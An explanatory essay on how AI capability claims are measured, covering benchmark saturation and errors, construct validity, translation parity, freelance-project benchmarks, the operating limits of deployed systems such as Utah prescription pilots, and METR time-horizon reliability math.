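A benchmark avoids the problem of the missing attempts, because the number of tasks is known in advance. But it is only useful while the scores differ. Five years ago OpenAI trained a model to solve primary-school maths problems. The model scored 55% on a test, and a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2023 the company's best model could pass the test easily. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that it can no longer be used to compare them.

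Researchers then moved to harder tests. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison lists the progression from primary-school problems to high-school competition problems, then a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, and finally the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI expanded its testing on open research problems after its existing maths benchmarks saturated.

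Saturation is a real achievement, since a system that scores 98% on school problems can do most school problems, but it doesn't mean that the system has solved mathematics. The remaining 2% of its answers might be marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. On an easy test, mistakes in the key can outnumber mistakes by the best systems, and at that point a higher score no longer means a better system.

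τ-bench, a benchmark released in 2024, has a particularly large number of such mistakes. It tests how well agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, for instance by changing a booking without breaking the airline's rules. When researchers later checked the 50 airline tasks, they found errors in 24 of them. If all 24 errors counted against an agent that did everything correctly, it would score 52%.

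Scoring errors can also make agents look better than they are. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu, Daniel Kang and colleagues showed that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In many of those tasks, the agent was supposed to refuse the customer's request and leave the booking unchanged. The benchmark mainly checked whether the booking records were correct at the end, so on these tasks an agent that ignored the customer got the same score as one that applied the rules.

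Another problem is that test questions leak. Benchmarks end up on the internet, where developers collect training data, and a model may reproduce answers that were in that data. Errors in the answer key can help expose this. If the key is wrong on five questions out of 100, a system that answers everything correctly will score 95. A system that scores 99 must have given at least four wrong answers that match the key, most likely because its training data included the key or something copied from it.

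A more direct test is to write new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote over a thousand primary-school maths problems to match the style and difficulty of the ones OpenAI had used. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word tended to have larger drops. But the leading models did about as well on both sets, so leaks could not explain their high scores.

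### Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark might have a perfect answer key and no leaks and still not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. They faced it long before AI researchers did, because nobody can measure intelligence or personality directly, the way they can measure height.

Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). They found that about half set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without defining it clearly, and that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. They describe several ways to examine a benchmark's validity, including content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. A customer service test that included only refunds would lack content validity, since a good agent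 also has to handle complaints and questions.

Researchers can also compare benchmarks with one another. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should generally do well on the rest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this convergent validity, and pairs it with discriminant validity, which requires the pattern of scores to separate one ability from another. Discriminant validity is harder to achieve because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores on a maths benchmark and a history benchmark may rise together even though they test different things.

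For someone deciding whether to use a system, the most important comparison is between its test score and its results outside the test. A benchmark called "customer service" is useful to an airline if agents that score well on it also serve the airline's passengers well. Checking this requires data on real passengers, which public benchmarks seldom have.

### The claim of human parity in translation

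In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system could translate Chinese news into English as well as people could. Hany Hassan and colleagues, who built the system, asked bilingual raters to score translations by people and by the machine. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. This definition is clear and easy to check, but a small or careless test is less likely to detect a difference, which makes parity easier to achieve.

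Microsoft's raters were crowd workers who saw one sentence at a time. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison that year with professional translators, who judged both single sentences and whole articles. When the translators compared single sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine's version 50% of the time, which was not a significant preference. With whole articles, they preferred the machine's version only 37% of the time and the human version significantly more often. A machine that translates each sentence separately might give the same company two different names in one article, and a rater who sees only one of those sentences can't notice the mistake.

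Antonio Toral and colleagues, also in 2018, found another problem in the test set. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, so Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate again. When Toral's group used only text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the system's. Professional translators also saw a larger difference between human and machine translations than other raters did.

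None of this showed that Microsoft had misreported its results. Its system had matched people on isolated sentences from that test, as judged by those raters, but "human parity" was a poor description of that result. Organisers of later translation competitions stopped using test sentences that were themselves translations.

General-purpose large language models (LLMs) have since overtaken the specialised machine translation (MT) systems of 2018. The 2024 report from WMT, a yearly comparison of translation systems, is titled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. The 2025 report called for an end to testing on easy texts, because the best systems had become too good at translating them to be told apart.

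Machine translation is now deployed at scale, but its coverage depends on whether one counts languages, speakers or uses. Google Translate handles about 250 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, although most people speak at least one of them. Translation between major languages is good enough for reading a foreign newspaper that few people would pay a human to do it. But in 2024 the US health department issued a rule that required hospitals to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts, since a patient can't tell whether a fluent consent form has the wrong dose.

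### From test questions to paid projects

One way to make a benchmark more realistic is to use work that somebody paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, video production, computer games and data analysis. Each consists of the client's instructions, any files needed for the job, and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

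An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Three people then compare the two results and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The researchers call the share of accepted projects the automation rate. They first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They kept 230 of the projects private to prevent leaks.

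In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% on the freelance projects. Models of the same generation did very well on knowledge tests and came close to professionals on some shorter office tasks. Many of the failures on the freelance projects were basic. Agents delivered corrupt or empty files in 17.6% of cases and incomplete work in 35.7%. Failures included eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. A benchmark that only requires a paragraph or a number would not detect such failures.

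Thirteen months later, the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic also gave scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Applied to all 240 projects, the best scores correspond to about 6 accepted projects in 2025 and about 99 in 2026. The low 2025 score was good evidence that high test scores had not yet translated into finished work, but it was a poor basis for predicting how long that would last.

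The index can overstate or understate how well AI does remote work compared with people. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work that is hard to evaluate on a website. They point out that an AI with a score of 100% might therefore still be worse than people at other remote work. But the human standard is higher than what a client would get by hiring a freelancer at random. The freelancers supplied samples of their past work and the researchers then removed unsuitable projects, so the index leaves out the professionals' failures.

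It is also unclear how useful a 41.3% success rate would be to a client. The raters needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge work that typically takes a professional more than a day, but they could compare it with the professional's version, which a client using an AI instead wouldn't have. Clients who can spot bad work without that comparison may save a lot of money by trying an AI first, but those who can't would accept unusable work more often than not.

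## What does a system that works only under set conditions leave unsolved?

If a client gives an AI agent only the kinds of freelance project it usually gets right, its success rate will rise above 41.3%, although the agent hasn't changed. Most AI systems that work dependably do so within limits, which may concern the inputs, the outputs, the place, the time and money available, or the help that people give. Each kind of limit can raise the measured success rate, and each may leave somebody else with work or expense. Readers can't see what has been left to others if a claim doesn't state the limits.

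### Limits on inputs and outputs

Planning programs work only on problems that someone has already written in a formal language. To plan deliveries, for example, a person lists where every lorry and parcel is, what each lorry can carry and which roads join which places. The program then searches for a sequence of trips that delivers everything. The OECD rates such planners as superhuman in well-defined areas like logistics. They do so well partly because the input is unambiguous and contains every fact they need. Their success rate doesn't include the work of writing that input. If the person who wrote it forgot that a bridge is closed to lorries, the program may plan a route across it.

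A pilot in Utah shows how limits on outputs work. An AI system built by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. TechTarget reports that the system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. In effect, it can only renew a prescription or refer the patient to a doctor.

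Being able to refer hard cases greatly raises a system's success rate on the rest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. About 66% of all requests (72% × 91%) therefore led to a renewal that the first doctor accepted. The AI referred the other 28%. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors considered 69% of these referrals appropriate, so up to 9% of all requests may have gone to a doctor needlessly.

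Both outlets also report a higher figure, 97%, for the share of renewals that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate. The second doctor reviewed cases the first had not approved, so the extra review could only raise the figure. Even the 91% comes from a small sample. A system could reach 100% by renewing only the easiest prescription and referring everyone else, so this kind of success rate means little without the share of cases the system attempted.

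### Limits on place, and the SAE driving levels

Driverless trains have run on some underground lines for decades, but Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) point out in *AI Watch* that the same technology may not be ready for general railways. A metro tunnel has no level crossings, cattle or fallen trees, and on many driverless lines glass doors keep passengers off the track. Engineers removed most of the hazards instead of building a train that could deal with them. The trains have a good record, but it depends on tunnels and doors that cost money to build.

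Operating conditions are the places, inputs and circumstances for which a system is designed and approved. In driving, engineers call them the operational design domain, which may include road types, a range of speeds, weather and time of day. These conditions are also part of the best-known scale of driving automation, from the engineering standards body SAE International.

| SAE level | Who does what |
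|---|---|
| 0 | A person drives; the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency |
| 1 | A person drives, while the car helps with either steering or speed |
| 2 | The car controls both steering and speed, but a person must watch the road throughout |
| 3 | The car drives within its operating conditions; a person must take over when alerted |
| 4 | The car drives within its operating conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop without a person |
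| 5 | The car drives anywhere that a competent human driver could |

The levels of driving automation describe how the car and the person divide the work. They don't measure how safely the car drives or how many places it can go. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace can be level 4, and so can a taxi that covers a whole city. When Mercedes began selling a level 3 system in Germany in 2022, it worked only on certain motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, so in practice it was limited to traffic jams. Level 2 cars could already steer themselves on far more roads if the driver kept watching.

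"Level 4" means that nobody needs to sit ready at the wheel under certain conditions, but the label doesn't specify where or when. Waymo's driverless taxis, for instance, are level 4 within mapped service areas and have remote staff to advise them. No car has reached level 5, which would require driving without such limits.

### Limits on time and money

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Earlier language models had done badly on them, and some researchers treated the score as a breakthrough. To get that score, o3 made over a thousand attempts at each puzzle and combined them into an answer.

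Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that, according to François Chollet, who created the test, o3 cost about $30 a task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. The efficient mode scored 75.7%. On a hundred puzzles, the less efficient mode would cost about $300,000 instead of $3,000 and solve about 12 more, which comes to roughly $25,000 for each extra puzzle solved. The high score was a real demonstration, but hardly anyone would have paid that much for an answer, and the percentage alone doesn't show the cost.

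The high price that made the 2024 result useless in practice lasted little more than a year. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a task. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at about 50 cents a task, and the test is now saturated.

### Human help

In January 2026, The Lancet published the full results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the first group, an AI program gave each woman's mammograms a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the others. The radiologists could see the score and the places the program had marked as suspicious. In the second group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

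In one trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

This is strong evidence that radiologists do better with this program, but the detection of 80.5% of breast cancers can't be credited to the program alone, because a radiologist made every final decision. Some radiologists probably noticed cancers that the program had missed, and others may have dismissed correct warnings, so the program alone might have done better or worse. The trial can't separate these effects because it had no group in which the program decided by itself. It tested the arrangement a hospital would use if it kept its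 radiologists, but a hospital that planned to replace them would need a trial of the program alone.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first-time prescriptions for acne. The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company. The pilot has several kinds of limits, most of which the state has written down.

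The inputs are a medical questionnaire and photographs of the face from five angles, supplied by adults with mild or moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review* reports that the system may not treat severe acne, and that pregnancy and a weakened immune system are among the conditions that rule a patient out. The system chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It cannot prescribe pills. Restricting the outputs this way makes the choice easier and limits the damage from a wrong one, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling.

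Human help decreases in stages.

| Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, after the AI has sent it |
| From then on | A sample of at least 10% |

To advance, the AI must reach a certain number of patients, and its prescriptions must match the reviewing doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). It must also catch every "hard stop", a case in which the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and a doctor should step in. Nolla has to report harmful side effects to the state within 24 hours. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, covers only the activities in the company's written proposal,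 and isn't a state endorsement.

Few capability claims are this specific, but the success criterion has weaknesses. Doctors who see the AI's choice before making their own may go along with it when several treatments would be acceptable. Agreement also doesn't show that a patient's skin improved. Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, but that figure has the same problem. The rule about hard stops is stricter, but if only five of the first 100 patients should trigger one, a perfect record would be based on just five cases.

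The claim "AI prescribes acne medicine" also means different things at different stages. In the first stage, an AI and a doctor work together. By the last, up to nine in ten prescriptions will get no human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law of 24 November 2026 in which Utah officials define "meaningful review" of an AI's output. A clinician must judge the output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the power to change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count. By this definition, only the first 100 acne patients get meaningful review.

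### Narrow and ready, or broad and experimental

A product can look finished or barely started depending on how broadly someone describes its task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed a chart that shows both descriptions at once. Its vertical axis is the technology readiness level, a nine-point scale that NASA introduced and the European Commission adapted. At level 3, researchers have shown by experiment that an idea can work, and at level 5 they have tested the technology in conditions close to real ones. At level 7, a prototype works in the setting where people will use it. At level 8, the system is complete and regulators have certified it, and at level 9 it has worked successfully in actual use.

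The horizontal axis is generality, or how broad the task is. Each step to the right must include everything in the previous step and add something harder. For each step, the researchers rated the best system built by 2020, and a panel of specialists reviewed the ratings. The resulting line usually slopes downwards.

Their clearest example is the home cleaning robot. A robot that vacuums floors is at level 9, and many homes have one. A robot that also picks things up, cleans under them and puts them back, with children and pets around, was at a much lower level. Both are cleaning robots, so whether cleaning robots are ready depends on which task is meant. *RAIL*, a 2026 proposal for rating readiness automatically, treats any readiness rating as ill-defined until someone has fixed the scope of the task.

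Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suspect that if readiness drops sharply as the task gets broader, the broader task needs new basic research. If readiness stays fairly constant but middling, the remaining obstacles may have more to do with safety, ease of use or what society expects of the technology.

Nolla's app would be at level 7 for mild and moderate acne. It treats real patients, but Utah has not given it the certification that level 8 requires. The technology is at about level 5 or 6 for a broader task, such as prescribing for any complaint, because researchers have tested AI doctors mostly in simulated consultations. AI for mammography is at level 9 as an aid to radiologists. It is at about level 5 or 6 as a replacement for them, because most of the evidence comes from running programs on stored images.

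To broaden, the acne app would have to handle more illnesses, whereas the mammography program would have to do the same job with less help. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues combine such differences into a single axis, which makes the chart readable but can conflict with their method. For driving, they used the SAE levels of automation to measure generality, and put readiness at level 9 for cars up to SAE level 2 and only 1 to 3 for SAE level 5. Their method requires each level of generality to include everything the lower levels can do, but an SAE level 4 shuttle that can't leave its car park can't do everything an SAE level 2 car can do on a motorway.

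A system can also have high readiness without being deployed at scale. The ratings leave out cost, regulatory delays and whether people accept the technology, so a system could reach level 9 while only a few hospitals use it.

### Do the limits widen?

Many engineers consider limits a sensible way to build systems. Within fixed limits, real cases resemble the test cases, so a system's measured success rate is more likely to hold. Developers can choose limits under which failures do little harm, as Nolla did with creams and gels, and use what they learn to move on to harder cases. A narrow system can also be useful in itself, as a robot vacuum keeps floors cleaner even if no one ever builds a robot that tidies up.

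A sceptic would reply that the limits may exclude whatever made the problem hard. Teaching a robot to steer around chair legs does little to help it decide which objects on the floor are rubbish. If robot vacuums never lead to robots that clean a whole house, then "home cleaning, under constraints" describes only vacuuming. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues similarly say that robot vacuums have reached level 9 without transforming society, while a robot that did all the cleaning would affect millions of jobs.

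The sceptic's objection is strongest when someone adds a limit after a failure, because a company that can declare every failed case outside its operating conditions can never be shown to be wrong. Narrowing a system is reasonable if the company announces it. After Utah's medical licensing board protested about the Doctronic pilot, the state removed two drugs from the pilot's list, HealthDay reports. That change is public. Quietly leaving the same drugs out of the statistics could have made the AI seem to improve.

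Whether the engineers or the sceptics are right about a particular system depends largely on what happens when its limits widen. Permission to do more isn't enough, because a regulator or customer can grant it without good evidence. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep" in the Doctronic pilot. She fears that once people have accepted an AI tool, its maker may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Nolla's agreement offers some protection against this because every party must sign any change to the proposal. But the company already hopes to expand, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that he would like to accept patients from the age of 13 (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

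If the state agrees, Nolla should count the results for teenagers separately. Otherwise, good results for adults could hide failures among teenagers, as the invoice software's overall rate of 95.6% hid a rate of 90% on unusual forms.

The effort each extension takes also matters. If the tenth kind of invoice takes the programmers as long as the first, they have built ten narrow systems and will probably need another for the eleventh kind. But if each new kind takes less work than the last, and the software begins to handle some kinds that nobody prepared it for, the narrow version was a step towards the broad one. ARC-AGI answers became cheaper because of models that had also improved at many other tasks, which favours the engineers' view.

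Finally, the amount of human help per case should fall, or at least not rise, as the limits widen. Doctronic's system referred 28% of requests to doctors in its first months. If the company doubled its list of drugs and referrals rose to 64%, the share of requests the AI renewed would fall by half, from 72% to 36%.

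## Why is it hard to go from usually working to almost always working?

An AI system can refer fewer cases to people only if it makes fewer mistakes on the cases it handles alone. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, called the slow work of reducing mistakes the "march of nines". In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work.

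Around 2014, Karpathy took a flawless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car and thought self-driving was very close. But his team at Tesla got through only two or three nines of reliability in five years, and he said there were more to go. He thinks serious software is similarly hard to make reliable enough, since one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. He doesn't think this applies to casual programming, where a failure does little harm.

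If Karpathy is right, progress will appear to slow even when engineers work at a steady pace, because each added nine of reliability is worth fewer percentage points than the last. But he drew the rule mostly from one project, and he wasn't sure how many nines that project had gained. Whether the rule holds elsewhere depends on what causes the failures.

### Errors add up over long tasks

If a task has *n* steps that must all go right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent completes a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete the 100-step task 90% of the time, it needs a 99.9% success rate on each step, and to complete it 99% of the time, it needs 99.99%.

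Cutting the failure rate of a whole task tenfold therefore requires cutting the failure rate of every step tenfold. Making the task ten times as long requires the same improvement in every step just to keep the overall success rate the same. This is why a model that answers single questions well can still be a poor agent on many-step tasks.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, and often they don't. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions for one task in a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

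Failures can also become more likely as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent builds on its earlier mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, found that the failure rate accelerated during long runs. In one experiment, performance collapsed within as few as sixteen steps that the agent chose itself. A benchmark of shorter tasks would not have shown this.

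The calculation also assumes that every error is fatal, but an agent that runs its own code, sees an error message and fixes the bug loses only a little time. If an agent with 99% success per step repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same as an agent with 99.9% success per step. Teaching an agent to notice its mistakes may be much easier than teaching it to make ten times fewer.

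### Rare failures are hard to find

Engineers usually fix the most common failures first. The remaining ones are rarer and more varied, and Karpathy describes them as pockets of behaviour that need patching.

Whether each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work depends on how quickly the causes of failure become rarer. Suppose every cause takes the same work to fix. If each cause is half as common as the one before, fixing the three or four most common cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, and fixing the next three or four does so again. This fits Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same work. But if the second most common cause is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on through the squares, the first tenfold cut takes 6 fixes, the next about 55 and the one after that about 550, so Karpathy's rule would be far too optimistic.

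Rare failures also take longer to find. If a particular fault spoils one invoice payment in 10,000, a firm that pays 1,000 invoices a month will see it about once every ten months. Across ten thousand such firms, it would happen about 1,000 times a month. The developer would then have plenty of examples to learn from, if the firms noticed and reported them. Showing that a fix has worked takes many more attempts. Wide use is a good way to find rare failures, but only where people can tolerate them.

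Patel objected to the comparison with driving because much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves a car down the road. Language models already have a good deal of common sense, so using them in a new field might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. One better model could then remove hundreds of rare causes of failure at once. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he thought language models still had many gaps.

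Later results give Patel some support. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, and developers couldn't have achieved this by fixing failures one by one, because almost all of the index's freelance projects were private. But this was an improvement from rarely working to sometimes working, so it is weak evidence about how hard it will be to add each further nine of reliability.

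### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. Task length means how long the task takes a person, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

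METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) If nobody has produced a reliable time, METR uses an estimate. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a failure.

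Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task. METR fits *h* and β separately to each agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than its 80% horizon. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour.

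The human times are a weak point. METR's 2026 set of 228 tasks includes 31 that should take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. About 80% of its time estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. METR also warns that this set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

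METR has since had to look for harder tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs to help with AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

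### From 50% to 99%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human work. If *T*₅₀ is its 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

The earlier calculation also works with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so its success rate has a half-life of one day.

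In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. In Ord's model, an agent with that horizon could do the following.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a measured 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model's prediction was roughly right in that case. The prediction was less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6, at nearly four hours when the measured 80% horizon was about one.

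Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had found that the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton's curve, written in terms of the 50% horizon, is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^κ)

with κ at about 0.6 for most AI agents. (If κ is 1, this is Ord's original formula.) A falling failure rate sounds like good news, but for a given 50% horizon it means that more of the failures come early, so short tasks are less safe than Ord had thought. The 99% horizon of the 16-hour agent shrinks from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds.

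Hamilton's curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord says they give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

It isn't clear that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve as a falling failure rate within each task. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours for the agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent will complete 58% of two-hour tasks. If one constant failure rate applied to all tasks, it would then complete 34% of four-hour tasks, but with this mixture it completes 45%. Most of the four-hour tasks it completes are easy ones, where extra length lowers its success rate much less. The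 overall failure rate per minute therefore falls, although it is constant for each kind of task.

Zhao used repeated attempts at the same tasks to distinguish between the two explanations. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results were evidence against a failure rate that falls during a task. That finding depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and the results from METR's newer data were less clear.

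Figures on real work also suggest a mixture of easier and harder tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the agents had failed at the same constant rate on every task, doubling the length would have cut their success rate from 46% to about 21%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A developer who wants another nine of reliability may therefore gain more from working on the hard kinds of task than from making every step slightly less likely to fail.

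These agents are far from reliable even on short jobs. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with METR's 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The estimates cover different models and measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field might need only a tenth as long. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

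METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR answers that higher-reliability horizons will probably follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends so far. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

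Even if METR is right about the trend, the gap between the horizons will remain. In Ord's original model, each additional nine of reliability beyond 99% (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) divides the horizon by ten, so an agent gains a nine on tasks of a given length whenever its horizon grows tenfold. That takes about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 figures, put the growth at about tenfold a year, and at that rate an agent would gain a nine every year.

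This resembles Karpathy's rule that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, except that here each nine takes the same amount of time. The two differ because developers have been putting more money and other resources into each year of progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

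The trend may also not extend to the highest success rates. METR's March note says that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have almost doubled, to over two hours. One alternative curve that METR tried never rises above a 99.5% success rate, however short the task, so on that curve an agent has no 99.9% horizon. People may have a similar limit, since some research suggests that they fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts.

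### The same task, eight times

An agent that succeeds half the time might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail the rest. Researchers can distinguish these cases by repeating each task and calculating pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If attempts at a task are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, its pass^*k* is *p*ᵏ. The pass^*k* for a set of tasks is the average across the tasks.

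METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its average success rate is 50%. The table compares this pattern with two others that have the same average, and adds pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

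| Pattern of success | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds half the time | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Half always, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-5 would get all eight of eight attempts right on about a third of tasks, although its average alone might lead someone to expect almost none. Other models are also more consistent than their averages suggest. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

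Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated how long a task can be if an agent must have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts. This horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon for a single attempt. In Ord's original model it would be four times shorter, so repeated success is easier than that model implies.

Consistency is useful to a firm that needs the same job done every week, because the firm can try the agent a few times and keep it only if it succeeds. It helps much less when a firm's jobs are all different. If such a firm gives GPT-5 eight tasks picked at random from the same range, the chance that all eight succeed is still about 0.4%.

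### Retrying until a check passes

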